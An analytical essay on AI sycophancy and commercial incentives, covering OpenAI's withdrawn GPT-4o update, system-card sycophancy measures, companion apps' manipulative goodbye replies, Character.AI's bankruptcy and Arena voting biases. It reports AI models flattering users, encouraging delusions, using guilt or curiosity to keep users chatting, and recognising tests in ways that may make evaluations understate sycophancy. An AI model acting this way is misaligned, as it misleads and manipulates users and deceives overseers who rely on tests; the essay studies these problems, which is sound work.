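Offline tests do not depend on users' reactions, and companies now publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports released with a model. Anthropic reported that its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than the older Claude Opus 4.1 on its measures of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but found that it gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, Anthropic's term for those that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring both makes sense because a model could score well on avoiding flattery by disparaging every plan users proposed.

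OpenAI has concentrated on emotional harm. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* describes an October 2025 update for which the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts. The update cut responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65 to 80 percent. With it, OpenAI introduced a test of whether the model encourages unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra does better than its predecessor on emotional reliance among users under 18.

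These results count against the most pessimistic version of the argument that satisfaction hides manipulation. Companies are measuring and reducing validation and attachment even though many users enjoy them. However, each new release may not bring progress. In September 2026, Anthropic reported mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5 on a set of safety tests that includes users' wellbeing.

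The tests are best at finding problems the company already knows about. OpenAI builds its hardest tests from real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the scores do not show how often such failures occur in normal use. This approach is sensible for fixing known faults, but it can't count the 40 hidden patterns in the complaints example. A general test can also miss flattery that appears only with certain users, as it did in the simulation.

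Models increasingly recognise tests, too. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis linked a choice the model made to its recognition that it was being tested in 43 percent of the automated test conversations, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the company gives little idea of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic had found only modest effects for Sonnet 5. If a model is more candid when it suspects a test, its score will understate how sycophantic it is with users.

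Even an accurate test protects users only if a bad result can stop a release. When a new version flatters users slightly more and also retains more of them, the company has to decide which result matters more. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update in April 2025 after favourable A/B results.

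## What did the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update in April 2025 show?

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing an update to it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that it flattered them absurdly. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

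Companies seldom explain how they came to release a bad product, but OpenAI did so twice by 2 May 2025, first in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) and then at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), in The New York Times, described events inside the company, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

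### How the update passed OpenAI's checks

The update combined several changes, including better memory, fresher data and more use of feedback from users. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

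Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.4 points. If it counts for 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. The flattering answer wins once the thumbs signal counts for more than a third of the total, so a fairly modest change in the weights can reverse which answer training rewards.

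The thumbs data may not have created the flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* traces most sycophancy to earlier stages of training. If the main signal was restraining sycophancy, the tendency was already there. The paper also points out that explanations based on users' preferences draw attention away from developers' decisions. In this case, OpenAI decided how much weight to give the thumbs data and chose to release the result.

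Before the launch, the company had several kinds of evidence about the update.

| Check | What OpenAI learned |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Results were generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Little about flattery, since they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users liked the new version |
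| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Nothing, because the launch process did not include one |

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because the figures were favourable, despite a few people's unease. A week later, it called this decision "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the same choice in more detail. Engineers had built many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful. The winner was known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI by then, although when the company began tracking usage closely in early 2023, some staff had asked why it mattered. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations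 and validated users in over-the-top language.

The two accounts differ on how far OpenAI had recognised the problem before the launch. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had already set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, people inside the company knew about the problem and lacked only a measurement of it to weigh against the retention figures. They could have measured it, since Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Fortune noted at the time that OpenAI already had a policy against flattering users in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave.

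### Why the public disliked what test users had liked

After OpenAI released the version that had won the A/B test, users posted examples of ChatGPT calling them geniuses. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

One possible reason is that an A/B test measures averages, while a vocal minority can cause a public outcry. If one user in 10,000 dislikes an update enough to post about it, a test on 100,000 people would produce ten complaints, and a release to 500 million would produce 50,000.

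The time frame of the feedback may also have mattered. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If users tire of praise within days, a longer test would have caught the problem. But in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by a flattering assistant.

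I find a third explanation at least as plausible, though nobody has published data that would test it.

When the assistant tells someone in an A/B test that their idea is brilliant, they have no way of knowing that it says much the same to everyone. After the full release of the update, users could compare screenshots and see strangers getting the same praise for worse ideas, which made the praise less valuable to them.

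Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions cancelled subscriptions. The company acted on a weekend of complaints and internal signals, before customers had much time to leave. That still counts as market correction, but the warning came from public ridicule, after the ratings and retention figures had been favorable.

### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI replaced HH with an update from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. After the withdrawal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

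HH reached everyone on a Friday, and OpenAI had begun withdrawing it by Monday. OpenAI restored GG, which flattered users less, and GPT-4o remained the default model until August, so the milder flattery lasted for months. OpenAI did adjust the restored version's system prompt, but it acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that this changes a model's answers less than further training does. Comparing HH with GG isn't a clean experiment, since GG had real advantages and OpenAI was already working on a replacement, but it is the closest thing the episode offers to a test of milder flattery.

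The first sign of trouble had come in March, when Altman and other OpenAI executives received enthusiastic emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet looking for signs of psychological distress. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, some of which led to lawsuits. The cases don't all date from the months when GG was the default, and reporters can't show how many would have happened with a more candid model. Some of these people had been returning daily for hours at a time, which counts as success when a company measures retention.

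### What OpenAI changed

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected people to find the change fairly subtle. Outsiders can't easily check the promise to block launches, because a blocked launch leaves no public trace.

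Developers can test their models for sycophancy. For GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, OpenAI graded answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward signal. The model that replaced GPT-4o scored 0.052 on a fixed set of test messages, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI also graded a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69 percent less common in answers to free users and 75 percent less common in answers to paying users. Its A/B test of the April update had not measured sycophancy.

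In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran an outside test of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another language model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience, and research assistants copied its messages by hand into the ordinary ChatGPT website. Two of the research assistants graded every reply over 20 turns. GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour (flattery, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions, weighted by severity) as GPT-5. But GPT-5 averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply, and flattered the user more often than it challenged them.

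The study covered only 14 opening scenarios, and the two graders agreed only moderately, but it used human judgement to confirm an improvement that OpenAI had measured itself. *Are you the asshole?* reports a similar result from a very different test, in which researchers altered mathematical theorems to make them false and then gave them to ten models. GPT-5 went along with the error 29 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the ten, while a DeepSeek model did so 70 percent of the time.

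These results can go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues also tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, the connection that software developers use. In mid-August, an earlier benchmark had recorded about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour from that version. When the team used the same prompts in early October, the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same. OpenAI updated GPT-5 that month to respond better to people in distress, which may explain some of the change. This change benefited users, but a harmful one would have been just as hard to see from outside.

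### The protest over GPT-4o's removal

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Customers protested, and the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI restored this more flattering model faster than it had responded to complaints about a flattering model in April, when it took about three days to start the removal.

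People did not necessarily want the flattery back. OpenAI (2026) attributed the protest to a subset of paying users who needed more time to move creative work to the new model and who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Warmth is different from sycophancy, and losing a familiar tool overnight is annoying in itself. But users who asked for GPT-4o could not get its warmth without its agreeableness. Evaluators at Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI models, slightly preferred GPT-4o, which the company described as "a sycophantic friend", to GPT-5, which it described as "a polite professional".

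By October, pressure was also coming from inside OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees quoted by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and treats people coming back as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Yet in a month-long study of 981 people that it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use it more, but either way, daily use is a poor measure of whether ChatGPT is good for someone.

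Altman then declared a "code red" in a memo on 1 December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that the memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed other work, including advertising. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported that the memo told employees to improve the product through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback of the kind that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI's internal dashboards showed that training on such feedback had significantly increased the number of daily users. Altman reportedly believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of this training and could now have its benefits.

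This belief may be correct. A company can use feedback from users while penalising flattery, though OpenAI says it did not do this adequately in April. But the memo shows that the lesson the company drew was about how to use this feedback safely, and that the feedback was still commercially valuable after the scandal.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Some users protested again, partly because they found its successor cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported, but this time OpenAI did not give way. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With hundreds of millions of daily users, that could be several hundred thousand people, but such a small share is evidence against the idea that most customers will seek out the most flattering model available. It isn't evidence that they prefer candour, because most people stay with whatever model a product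 gives them, and OpenAI had made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personable in response to the August protest, adding controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

### What a subtler version would have looked like

HH was easy to catch because it flattered everyone, in language so excessive that a screenshot was enough to show the problem. A version that stayed in use would have told the inventor of the soggy cereal cafe that the idea was poor. It would have given the shop owner a measured answer that listed three real strengths of the second site, mentioned that the rent needed watching and recommended going ahead. That answer would flatter the owner by saying too little about the rent, but a stranger who saw a screenshot would think the advice was competent.

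It would also have kept the old tone, since tone was what the expert testers noticed, and it would have arrived gradually. Five updates that each raised the share of supporting considerations by three percentage points would turn Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant into their more flattering one. Participants found even those two assistants almost equally useful, so users would hardly notice a single update.

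Finally, it would have passed the new tests for sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) shows how a model could pass them while still giving way to users. Parikh asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or whether to rent or buy a home, and allowed only yes or no answers. Some questions were neutral ("Is Luna the better choice?") and others fished for agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed slightly more often when the user fished. Newer OpenAI models increasingly did the opposite, and GPT-6.1 agreed 28 percentage points less often when the user fished.

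A developer who used only that wording would conclude the problem was solved. But when users said they had already chosen an option and then asked whether it was better, 105 of the 106 models agreed more often than they did with the neutral question, by 24 points on average. One version of GPT-5.6 agreed 28 points less when the user added "right?" and 48 points more when the user announced a decision. Nearly all the models also agreed more with a hesitant "maybe?" than with a confident "right?".

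Agreement does no harm in most of these cases, because both names suit a cat. Parikh also can't tell whether developers trained their models on questions of this form, and forced one-word answers are unlike ordinary advice. But the results do show that a model's resistance to flattering users can depend on how they phrase a question. The shop owner, who has more or less decided and wants to hear that the decision is sound, is likely to use the phrasing that still elicits agreement.

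Nobody would have to design this subtler version, because a company that withdraws only the updates users mock will keep the rest. OpenAI's newer practice of grading random samples of real answers should catch more of it than a fixed list of questions, because the samples contain whatever phrasing people use. It will still miss omissions that the grader doesn't recognise.

### How much one episode can prove

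The withdrawal is good evidence that public complaint can remove crude flattery within days, and that the embarrassment can change how a company trains its next model. It is much weaker evidence about flattery that users don't notice, because optimists and pessimists about market correction would both have expected the update to fail. If an optimist would have given its withdrawal a 95 percent chance and a pessimist 85 percent, someone who began undecided between them should now think the optimist 53 percent likely to be right.

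What happened after the withdrawal could be a clearer test of whether the market corrects sycophancy, but pessimists and optimists can both cite it. Pessimists can point to the months in which a model that Altman himself had called too sycophantic remained the default. Optimists can reply that OpenAI replaced it with a better model, even though many customers liked the new one less. By August, however, the company also faced critical press coverage and reports of serious harm, so customers weren't the only source of pressure. Kirgis and colleagues connect the improvement to that wider scrutiny.

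The episode also shows little about how much exposure harms a company. ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to 800 million by October, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports 900 million for February 2026. It missed OpenAI's target of a billion by the end of 2025, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) mentions that subscribers continued to leave, but does not link the missed target or the departures to flattery. Exposure followed by a quick repair evidently did little lasting damage. A company that had known about the flattery and defended it for a year might have suffered far more damage.

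Evidence is missing on the updates that nobody complained about. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and the public knows that two were too sycophantic only because one caused an uproar and Altman then mentioned the other. The company could run its present sycophancy test on all five and publish the scores beside each update's effect on retention. If the more flattering updates retained more users and stayed in place until someone ridiculed them, that would support the pessimists' case much more strongly than HH alone does.

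## Which business models pay an AI company to please its users?

Whether a company keeps an update that flatters users depends partly on how much their extra satisfaction is worth to it. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, advertising, sales to businesses, and usage-based fees from software developers. Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character, combine subscriptions, advertising and small purchases.

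| Business model | One more hour of use | One more month as a customer | One more correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Costs money and brings in nothing | Brings in the monthly fee | Pays if the user notices and stays |
| Advertising | Brings in money if the conversation suits an advertiser | Brings in another month of ads | Pays if the user notices and returns |
| Companion app | Brings in a little from ads, and may deepen an attachment that leads to a subscription | Brings in the fee, ads or both | Pays almost nothing, since few of these conversations have a correct answer |
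| Sales to businesses or per unit of use | Brings in a charge per unit, or costs money under a fixed price | Keeps the contract | Can win more work if the customer tests the results |

Each company in the table earns money by keeping customers. Accuracy adds to that income only indirectly, and only if customers can recognise it.

### Why heavy use can cost a company money

An AI company that charges a flat fee does not want subscribers to spend as long as possible with its product, though critics often assume that every AI company does. Each answer uses computing power, and the subscriber pays nothing extra for it. Even free users cost enough to matter. OpenAI let them refuse ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026).

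Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and chats for 30 hours a month, and each hour costs the company 20 cents. The company keeps $14 a month. If a more flattering version raises use to 33 hours, the company keeps only $13.40. But if 5 percent of subscribers cancelled each month before the change, the average subscriber stayed for 20 months and earned the company $280. The flattering version earns more per subscriber if it cuts monthly cancellations below about 4.8 percent. At 4 percent, the average subscriber stays for 25 months and earns the company $335.

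A company that charges a flat fee can therefore profit from flattery even though long conversations cost it money, because a small gain in loyalty outweighs the cost of the extra hours. But it loses money on users who chat for more than 100 hours a month, so it gains by suggesting that they take a break.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI similarly wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said that ChatGPT should help someone think through whether to leave a boyfriend, without giving them an answer.

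In the same statement, OpenAI said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want to subscribe long term. The promise about hours is easy to believe, because a company that earns its money from subscriptions loses little by keeping it. The promise offers less reassurance about flattery. If ChatGPT approved the shop owner's plan for a second shop in ten minutes, the owner could leave satisfied and return the next day for help with the lease, and every figure that OpenAI says it tracks would look healthy.

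### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. It showed them to adults using the free version or Go, a cheap subscription, but not to users on more expensive plans. By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. In October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, though The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of countries at 83.

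The advertising business is growing fast but earns little per person. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, so ads were bringing in less than a dollar a year per user, though many users saw no ads. At the $20 a month in the illustration, one subscriber brings in about as much as advertising to 240 average users. For now, OpenAI has much more to gain by turning a free user into a subscriber than by keeping that user in the chat for another hour.

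The value of an hour of conversation to advertisers also depends on its topic. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that works out what the user wants from several turns of conversation, followed by an auction for the advertising space. Advertisers have reason to bid for someone who spends three minutes comparing refrigerators, but probably not for someone who talks about a bereavement all evening, and OpenAI has promised to keep ads away from sensitive topics. Advertising therefore rewards conversations about buying things more than long or intimate ones. That could change as OpenAI finds new places for ads. In October it began testing them in the time that users spend waiting for a response (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*).

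OpenAI shows ads below ChatGPT's answers. It promises that the ads do not influence the answers and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model's accuracy if a company trained it to bring in advertising revenue. It also doubts that a model can reliably tell which of billions of personal questions are sensitive. These concerns are not evidence that OpenAI has broken its promises.

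OpenAI could keep that promise fully and still profit from encouraging users. If ChatGPT praises the shop owner's plan for a second shop, the owner comes back to ask about shelving, card readers and insurance, which gives OpenAI more chances to sell ads than if ChatGPT had talked the owner out of it. No advertiser has influenced any answer, but the version of ChatGPT that encourages people to go ahead would score higher in an A/B test that counted advertising revenue.

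Outsiders would find this hard to detect. If the same model serves subscriptions with and without ads, it will praise the shop owner's plan equally on both, so testing for bias towards advertisers by comparing answers to the same questions will not reveal the problem. The company can prevent it by excluding advertising revenue from the figures it uses to choose which model to release. OpenAI's promise about answers does not clearly commit the company to doing so.

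Anthropic has chosen to keep Claude free of advertising, according to Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*. This removes any reason to steer people towards purchases, but Anthropic still has a reason to please subscribers, since a company without advertising depends more heavily on renewals.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

A companion app sells the relationship itself, so its maker has a stronger reason than the maker of a general assistant to keep a conversation going. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, repeated this 200 times on each of six popular apps, and classified the replies by hand.

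The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.AI and 13.5 percent on Chai, an average of 37.4 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app evidently can let users leave without manipulating them. Flourish focuses on wellbeing, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time.

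To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built, called Jessie. When the participants said goodbye, Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines modelled on replies found in the audit. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges, set in a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

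| Reply to the user's goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to leave the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Curiosity: there is one more thing to say | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Guilt: the companion exists only for the user | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
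| Restraint: the companion grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |

Every manipulative line kept people in the chat longer. The guilt and restraint lines also made people much more inclined to leave the app for good, which is the reaction that market correction depends on. The curiosity line kept people longest, an average of 98 seconds compared with 16 after a neutral farewell, and did not increase their intention to leave. A company that tested all five lines and measured both use and cancellations would keep the curiosity line instead of the guilt line.

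People who read the curiosity line rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they weren't bothered enough to leave, warn others or want the company punished. The chain of correction therefore breaks at the third link, where the user complains or leaves, rather than the first, where the user notices. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, those who got the line expected no more enjoyment from continuing than those who got a neutral farewell. So the line isn't user-pleasing manipulation in the strict sense, though it would improve the same figures.

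People who say they would leave a fictional app may not cancel a real one, and users would soon tire of a companion that always had one more thing to say. The researchers also don't know where the apps' replies come from. Appeals to curiosity were by far the most effective and the least likely to drive people away, yet they appeared in only about 6 percent of farewells on the five apps. This is a hint that nobody had carefully optimised the replies, since companies that had tested them would presumably have used curiosity more. The language models may have been imitating clingy characters from fiction, in which case the apps could still become much better at keeping people.

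### Customers, courts or costs: the fall of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to millions of characters, most of them created by other users. In 2023 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion. In a complaint filed in January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) put its audience at more than 20 million people a month.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and later testified to the US Senate that it had designed its chatbots to keep children engaged by taking the place of the people in their lives (Garcia, 2025). Other families also sued. In October 2025, the company began restricting open-ended chats for users under 18, and it eventually ended them. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle several of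 the suits, Law360 reported.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The next day its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court a sworn account of its finances, which Rijo (2026) summarised in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. The app had about 12 million monthly users, and active users spent an average of two hours a day on it. In August 2026 the company took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from ads. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

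Those two hours a day were part of Character.AI's financial problem. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August, or about $7 million a month. That is 2.8 times its ad revenue in August. If computing costs and ad revenue both rise in proportion to conversation, each extra hour cost the company nearly three times what it earned from ads. The true ratio may be lower, because some of the computing probably went into developing models. Still, Character.AI had the devoted users that critics expect companies to seek, and it could not make a profit from them.

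Judging by these figures, customers did little to bring the company down. Monthly subscription revenue rose from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, a period that covers the lawsuits and most of the bad publicity. The company attributed much of the growth to more marketing. Monthly users fell from 20 million to 12 million, which could mean that people left in disapproval, but the exclusion of minors or a different way of counting could also explain the drop. Some users may have left because the product had become visibly worse in ordinary ways. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, writes that the company had degraded it to save money.

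Legal pressure had more effect. The company's clearest sacrifice of engagement for safety was its limits on minors, which it introduced while facing lawsuits and regulators. Legal trouble also deterred investors, according to Rijo, and a company losing $8 million a month cannot survive long without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company telling the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it short of cash.

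But costs were probably the main reason the company failed. Koebler reports that, according to the company's filings, the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems. To break even at the same level of spending, it would have needed about 2.6 times its August revenue. The lawsuits made it fail sooner, but a profitable company might have paid the settlements and stayed in business.

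High costs are a poor substitute for market correction because they don't depend on whether an app manipulates its users. They would have ruined an honest companion app with the same users and income. Costs also fall as computing gets cheaper, so users who spend two hours a day on an app become profitable. Other companies evidently expect to make money this way. Companion apps earned $150 million from mobile users in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023.

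Bankruptcy has not taken Character.ai off the market either. The company announced the results of its bankruptcy auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a newly formed company, bid more than $32 million for the brand, apps and AI models, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. A court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the platform running and preserve existing users' characters and chat histories.

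The buyer will not get minors' accounts. Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that forty-two state attorneys general had tried to block the sale over children's privacy, and that by their count the data included 2.1 million accounts belonging to American minors. After the auction, adults are therefore left with much the same companion under a new owner, who paid a small fraction of what investors once thought it was worth.

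### Do business customers pull assistants towards accuracy?

People who trust the market can point out that AI companies also sell to customers who are much harder to fool, such as a bank that tests assistants on past cases before it buys one. The bank pays for the assistant but its employees use it, so the AI company gains nothing from the bank by flattering a junior analyst if the analyst's forecasts get worse.

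This pressure works only on what the business checks. If the bank decides whether to renew by asking staff how much they like the assistant, flattery again helps the AI company. Many businesses also buy AI for their own customers to use. A lender whose assistant answers questions about loans will notice if the assistant quotes the wrong interest rate, because that costs the lender money. The lender has less reason to object if the assistant makes borrowers feel too confident. A companion app developer that pays for a model by usage is also a business customer, and it may test mainly whether people keep talking to the app.

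When a company trains one underlying model for everybody, consumers get some of the improvements that businesses demand. If businesses want better code and fewer factual errors, the shop owner also gets better scripts and more accurate tax dates. Consumers are less likely to benefit when businesses demand candour, because a company can change how candid a model is without changing what it knows, as Naveed and Fain did with instructions alone. A company could sell a candid version to banks and give a flattering one to everyone else.

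Companies might not bother to maintain separate personalities for businesses and consumers, so complaints from a business that finds its assistant too agreeable may change both. But business customers check most carefully in areas such as software, and they don't test how an assistant talks to their staff about family quarrels. Sharma and colleagues found far more risky conversations about relationships than about software.

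## Do public rankings based on user votes reward flattering models?

A customer who can't test several assistants on past cases can consult a public ranking instead. The best known, Arena, ranks models by user votes. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, was later renamed LMArena, and is now a company. If its voters favour flattery, AI companies have a reason to flatter people who aren't yet their customers.

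### How votes become a rating

A visitor to the site types a request and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, nobody can judge a model by its reputation. But, like a paid labeller, the visitor votes before anyone knows how the advice turns out.

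Arena then finds the set of ratings that best explains all the votes. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two equally rated models each win half the time. If one adopts a style that raises its win rate to 55 percent, its rating rises by 400 × log₁₀(55/45), or about 35 points. Companies use the same formula, apart from the scale, to turn labellers' choices into a reward signal.

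At the top of the ranking, 35 points is a lot. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the ranking, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1526 points in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026. The second-place model had 1522, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 20th with 1487. An extra 35 points would have put Kimi K3 level with the second-place model. Arena has since added newer models, and it treats gaps within the margin of error as ties.

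### What voters reward

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare pairs of answers from Arena on a list of traits, then checked which traits were associated with winning. Its measure runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the two answers often differ on a trait and voters usually choose the one with more of it.

| Trait of the answer | Link with winning votes |
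|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| Longer | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More examples | 0.10 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Admits more limitations or uncertainty | −0.05 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

Voters favour accuracy, at least as judged by a language model, but formatting and length are more strongly linked to winning. An assistant that admits it can't tell whether the shop owner's plan will cover the rent is at a slight disadvantage. Longer answers have room for more examples, so the traits overlap and the figures don't show how much each one contributes by itself.

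Tone also matters, though a cheerful tone is not in itself sycophancy. Arena used a language model to classify the tone of answers and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, an advantage worth about 100 points. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, but only 54 percent of the time, probably because some visitors ask the assistant to make fun of them.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded how far each answer endorsed the user's claim. In Arena's data, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4 percent of cases and less agreeable in 19.8 percent, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The two were equally agreeable in the rest. Some of that preference is healthy, because the gap was also clear when users had their facts right. But it widened to 23.4 points when users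 made a moral or interpersonal claim that was wrong.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much agreeableness raises a model's score. Suppose a model matches its rivals in everything else but gives the more agreeable answer whenever the two answers differ in agreeableness. It would win about 59 percent of those comparisons and half of the others, or 54 percent overall, which would add about 30 points to its score. However, only 12,759 of up to 50,000 sampled conversations were found to contain a claim to agree or disagree with. If a quarter of conversations contain one, the advantage shrinks to about 8 points, which would still have lifted the model in eighth place in November past the one in fourth. The estimate assumes that agreement caused the wins, which the data can't show.

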